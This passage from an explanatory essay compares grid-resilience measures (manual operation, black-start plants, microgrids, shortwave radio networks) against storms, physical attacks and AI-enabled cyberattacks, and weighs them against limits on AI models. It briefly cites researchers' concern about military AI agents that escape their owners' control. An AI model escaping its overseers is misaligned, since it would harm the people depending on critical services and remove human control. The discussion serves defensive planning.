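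AI changes the decision on the first measure only if the measure costs between $20 million and $28 million a year, because it was already worth buying for less than $20 million and still isn't worth more than $28 million. If the starting share were one half, the upper limit would be $60 million, and AI would change many more decisions.

### Which measures help after which causes

| Measure | Storms and accidents | Physical attacks | Hacking |
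|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | yes, when control systems fail | yes, when control systems fail | yes, while trained staff last |
| Black start | yes | yes | yes, if the hackers cannot disable it |
| Independent communications | yes | yes | yes |
| Fuel stocks and food plans | yes | yes | yes |
| Spare transformers | yes, if equipment is damaged | yes | only if the hackers destroy equipment |
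| Separating control networks from other networks | no | no | yes |

Some of the most useful measures against hackers are old ones. Dubber and Lazar, who worry about military AI agents that escape their owners, want critical services to keep manual overrides and analogue fail-safes (safety devices that work without software). They also call for paper copies of essential records, manual signalling and recovery procedures that don't need a network. They want operators to be able to cut off a compromised part, keep a reduced service going and recover it without outside help, but they don't propose a wholesale return to manual operation.

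Manual switching worked in Ukraine, but a company whose substations are normally unstaffed would have to pay crews to practise it, even though they may never need to do it. Dubber and Lazar blame cost and overconfidence for the neglect of these measures, though they do not estimate the cost. Paper diagrams and written procedures are cheap by comparison, but somebody has to keep them up to date.

Independent communications would let officials talk to each other, but somebody also needs the authority to make decisions, such as which power station gets diesel when it runs short. CSIS notes that CISA, which would coordinate the civilian response to a major cyberattack on the United States, has no clear power to direct other agencies.

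Fuel stocks also protect services that depend on the grid. The UK government warns that a national power outage can quickly disrupt water, communications and transport. Its 2026 risk assessment raised the failure of water infrastructure to the highest impact level after analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than expected. Generators and fuel at pumping stations would reduce that harm even if the blackout lasted just as long.

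Spare transformers are worth buying for storms, explosions and gunfire, but AI adds to their value only if hackers can destroy transformers in large numbers. An attacker can also keep the power off by corrupting relay settings without damaging any transformers, and spares would not help with that. Separating control networks protects against hacking but does nothing for a flooded substation. It can still be the best purchase for a site whose controllers are open to the internet, because disconnecting them costs so little.

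### Attackers respond to defences

When one substation gets a better firewall, attackers can switch to another, so measures against hackers may protect less than they seem to. Flood walls do not have this drawback, because protecting one substation from a river does not send the water to another.

Suppose losing substation A would cost $100 million and losing substation B would cost $80 million. The owner can afford to halve the loss at one of them or to divide the protection between them. A storm is equally likely to hit either, while an attacker chooses the one whose loss would cost more.

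| How the owner spends the money | Average loss from a storm | Loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $90 million | $100 million |
| All on A | $65 million | $80 million |
| Two-thirds on A, one-third on B | $67 million | $67 million |

Spending everything on A is slightly better against storms, but spreading the money is much better against an attacker, because protecting A alone only moves the attack to B. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds more generally that when chance decides which site suffers, the best policy is to concentrate on the sites where protection achieves most, whereas an enemy's choice of target makes it best to spread protection across the most vulnerable sites.

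Spreading the money across thousands of sites gets expensive. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a defender who has to divide a budget between the two dangers. In one example, a defender with a single target spends the whole budget on protecting it from terrorists. When there is a second target that the terrorists value more, the defender does better to protect the first from natural disasters and only the second from terrorists, and spends 10 percent less in total.

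They conclude that hardening separate targets becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, which favours protection from natural disasters and measures that work against all hazards. This does not apply to measures that protect every target at once, such as intelligence gathering. Replacing an insecure type of controller across a whole grid would be closer to that kind of measure than to building a fence around one substation.

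The model also shows that more defence can make an attacker try less hard, because attacking is no longer worthwhile, or harder, to make up for the lower chance of success. An attacker who is willing to gamble for spectacular damage may strike two targets together even if neither would be worth attacking alone. Protecting each substation just enough to make it an unattractive target on its own might therefore not stop someone who wants to disable fifty at once.

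Zhuang and Bier offer these results as qualitative guidance. They assume that each side knows what the other values and how well its defences work. Real attackers have to find this out, which has probably slowed them down when they wanted to change targets. If AI lets them learn a new site in weeks instead of months, they will behave more like the attackers in the model, and hardening a few sites will protect the grid less than it used to.

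Recovery measures keep more of their value because they help wherever the attack hits. But attackers can target them too. If a utility depends on two black-start plants, a hacker has two obvious targets to compromise in advance, whereas a storm would hit them only by chance. Stored fuel and printed instructions are much harder to attack remotely.

### More, smaller power sources

Johns Hopkins APL proposes changing the grid itself by deliberately using the small, dispersed power sources that give attackers more targets. Parts of the grid could disconnect during an attack and run as islands. The smallest islands, called microgrids, might supply a hospital or a military base from its own generators and batteries.

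The laboratory presents this as protection from several dangers. Microgrids already keep some buildings running after hurricanes, and Ukrainian officials want dispersed generation because Russia keeps bombing large power stations. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukraine's grid operator, argued for 200 plants of 5 MW each instead of one 1,000 MW plant.

The argument for replacing one large plant with 200 small ones is convincing for missiles. Ten accurate strikes on the small plants would remove 50 MW, while a few on the large one could remove all 1,000. The argument is less convincing for hacking, because an attacker has to pay for every missile but can copy an exploit to all 200 plants at almost no cost if they share a controller. The laboratory estimates that 90 to 100 percent of grid batteries installed in the United States contain at least one Chinese component.

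Dispersal could help most with restarting a dead grid. American operators rely on a few planned routes to carry power from a black-start plant to other stations, so an attacker can concentrate on those. Batteries with "grid-forming" inverters, which can set the voltage and frequency of a dead line, would give operators many more places to start from. British field tests have shown progress, but the technology still needs refinement. Most US grid batteries can supply full power for only about four hours, so they could start other power stations but not keep a city running for a week.

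The same batteries could also make a blackout worse. The laboratory cites a US Department of Energy warning that attackers might misuse these restart functions to make repeated restoration attempts fail. It also notes that NERC's rules class existing black-start systems as "low impact", the category with the weakest security requirements. NERC reviewed the classification in 2023 and kept it. The laboratory wants black-start systems moved to the highest category and their owners compensated for the extra costs. This would be a much smaller project than rebuilding the grid, and it would protect equipment that operators need after any large blackout.

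Building microgrids on a large scale would take much longer. San Diego Gas & Electric has twenty, totalling 95 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 average American homes. The Port of Los Angeles covers 7,500 acres and is too interconnected with the surrounding grid to separate easily. At the neighbouring Port of Long Beach, a project with 300 kilowatts of solar panels and a 250-kilowatt battery is meant to keep only the main security building running. If thousands of microgrids disconnected at once, they could also disturb the main grid's frequency and voltage.

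Johns Hopkins APL hopes that such a grid would discourage attacks as well as limit their damage. US intelligence agencies think China might attack infrastructure to cause panic and delay troop movements. If hospitals, water companies and bases kept their power, a blackout would cause less panic and delay, and Chinese leaders might decide that an attack was not worth the risk of retaliation. Storms can't be deterred in this way, and even for attacks the benefit is hard to count on, because nobody can observe an attack that a government decided against.

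### Preparing for months without industry

The cheapest proposal addresses the worst case. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) considered disasters that disable either a tenth or nearly all of the world's industry. They listed coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes, along with solar storms, pandemics and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over part of a continent. They knew of no numerical estimate of the chance of such a cyberattack, so their figures cover all causes combined.

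One paper proposes spending about $30 million to $50 million worldwide on radios, instructions and planning. About $5 million of that would buy 4,000 receivers with backup power and ten shortwave stations that can transmit across oceans. Four-fifths of the world's people could then reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. Experts would write and test instructions for treating water, making hand tools and farming without industrial fertiliser, and governments would plan where people should go if food could not reach the cities. The paper estimates that protecting the US grid from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting it from hackers would cost more.

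The researchers estimated the benefit with two models. The first used mainly Denkenberger's judgements and a poll of people at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Sandberg supplied the inputs for the second.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
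| Chance that the first dollar does more good than one spent on AGI safety | over 99% | 99% |
| Chance that the last dollar does | 88% | 50% |

The paper compares spending on industrial loss with spending one more dollar on safety research for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do at least as well, after the world has already spent $3 billion on that research. The first dollars for industrial loss achieve so much partly because hardly anyone had spent money on the problem. The paper counts less than $100,000 of direct work before 2021 and assumes that each further dollar achieves less than the one before.

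The main weakness is that nearly all the important numbers are judgements. The two models' estimates of the average good done per dollar differ by a factor of about 300. The poll's answers implied that the preparations would prevent 40 percent of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg's estimate was 3 percent. The authors are also associated with ALLFED, an organisation that works on such preparations, though two of the four have published on AGI safety. In their tests, reversing the result for the first dollars took pessimistic values for seven inputs at once in the first model and four in the second, which is reassuring only if those values are pessimistic enough.

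AI's effect on cyberattacks changes the value of preparing far less than the disagreement between the two models does. If cyberattacks were a tenth of the danger and AI made them five times as likely, the preparations would be worth 40 percent more, while the choice of model changes their value by about 30,000 percent. If either model is roughly right, the case for spending the first few million dollars on preparations was already strong before AI could carry out cyberattacks.

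Most of the plan would also be irrelevant to a one-week blackout. People would need to know where to find clean water and whether help was coming, not how to farm by hand. The radio network is therefore the part of the plan most likely to help during a blackout that a cyberattack could plausibly cause.

### Which blackout should trigger action?

AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards before releasing a model. A threshold works badly if other dangers would already have justified the safeguards. This is one reason GovAI advises against tying costly measures to its $100 billion scenario.

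A threshold set too high can also trigger too late. A developer that watched only for $100 billion attacks could release a model that already enabled $10 billion attacks, the level GovAI suggests watching for instead. The smaller attacks may also do more harm overall. Their expected damage is greater if they are more than ten times as likely as $100 billion attacks, and twice as great if they are 20 times as likely.

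The same reasoning does not count against general resilience. Manual operation, black-start plants and radios would reduce the damage from a $10 billion attack, a $100 billion attack and a hurricane, so a government can justify them without deciding which to expect. GovAI's reasoning would make it much harder to justify a stockpile of equipment useful only after a cyberattack on a third of the country. GovAI still finds the larger scenario useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure.

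### Would limits on AI do more per dollar?

A safety funder could work on limiting dangerous AI instead of strengthening the grid. Restricting one dangerous model might prevent attacks on grids, hospitals and banks at the same time, whereas a black-start plant protects only the places it can supply. GovAI's point about worse dangers in other domains supports this argument. If limits on AI greatly reduced the risk of an engineered pandemic, they could be worthwhile even if they did nothing to protect the electricity supply.

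For the grid alone, the answer again depends on how much of the risk came from cyberattacks to begin with. In the earlier example, AI raised the average loss from $100 million to $140 million a year. Perfect limits would remove the extra $40 million, or 29 percent of the new total. Resilience measures would do equally well if they prevented 29 percent of the loss from every blackout. If cyberattacks had started as half of the risk, perfect limits would remove two-thirds of the new total, and few resilience measures could match that.

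In practice, some attackers would get around the limits, and the limits might not last. Downloadable models have recently trailed the best restricted ones by a few months, and limits do little about states that build their own models. If restrictions on a model removed all of the extra loss but lasted only six months, they would save $20 million in the example with a starting share of a tenth. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that their preparations would stay useful for 20 to 25 years on average. Developers can restrict each new model too, but the protection lasts only until others catch up.

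Denkenberger and colleagues' comparison does not settle the matter, because it concerns AGI safety research in general and not restrictions on AI models that can hack. It does suggest that the case for resilience weakens as spending grows. In both of the paper's models, the first dollars were more likely to do more good if spent on resilience, but in the second model the odds were even for the last dollars. The objection could therefore hold for a $20 billion programme but not for a $5 million radio network.

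Different organizations are also responsible for restricting AI models and for making grids resilient. A Portuguese grid company cannot restrict an American or Chinese AI model, but it can train its staff to run substations by hand. An AI developer can delay a release but cannot buy a utility's transformers. So the two kinds of work compete for money mainly in the budgets of governments and large charities.

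Dubber and Lazar recommend both restricting AI cyberweapons and strengthening defences. They want governments to keep these weapons away from proxy groups, and researchers to think hard before publishing the parameters of models that can carry out whole attacks. But they fear that a ban alone would make defenders complacent and draw money away from defence, while the most reckless states and criminals ignored it. Denkenberger and colleagues considered the reverse problem, that a good backup plan might make people less careful about preventing the disaster. They also thought such a plan might deter terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation, and assumed that the two effects cancel out on average.

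Limits on AI could help the grid most by gaining time for repairs and training. In six months, utilities can disconnect exposed controllers, print procedures and run a restart exercise, but a large transformer ordered on the first day would take much longer to arrive.
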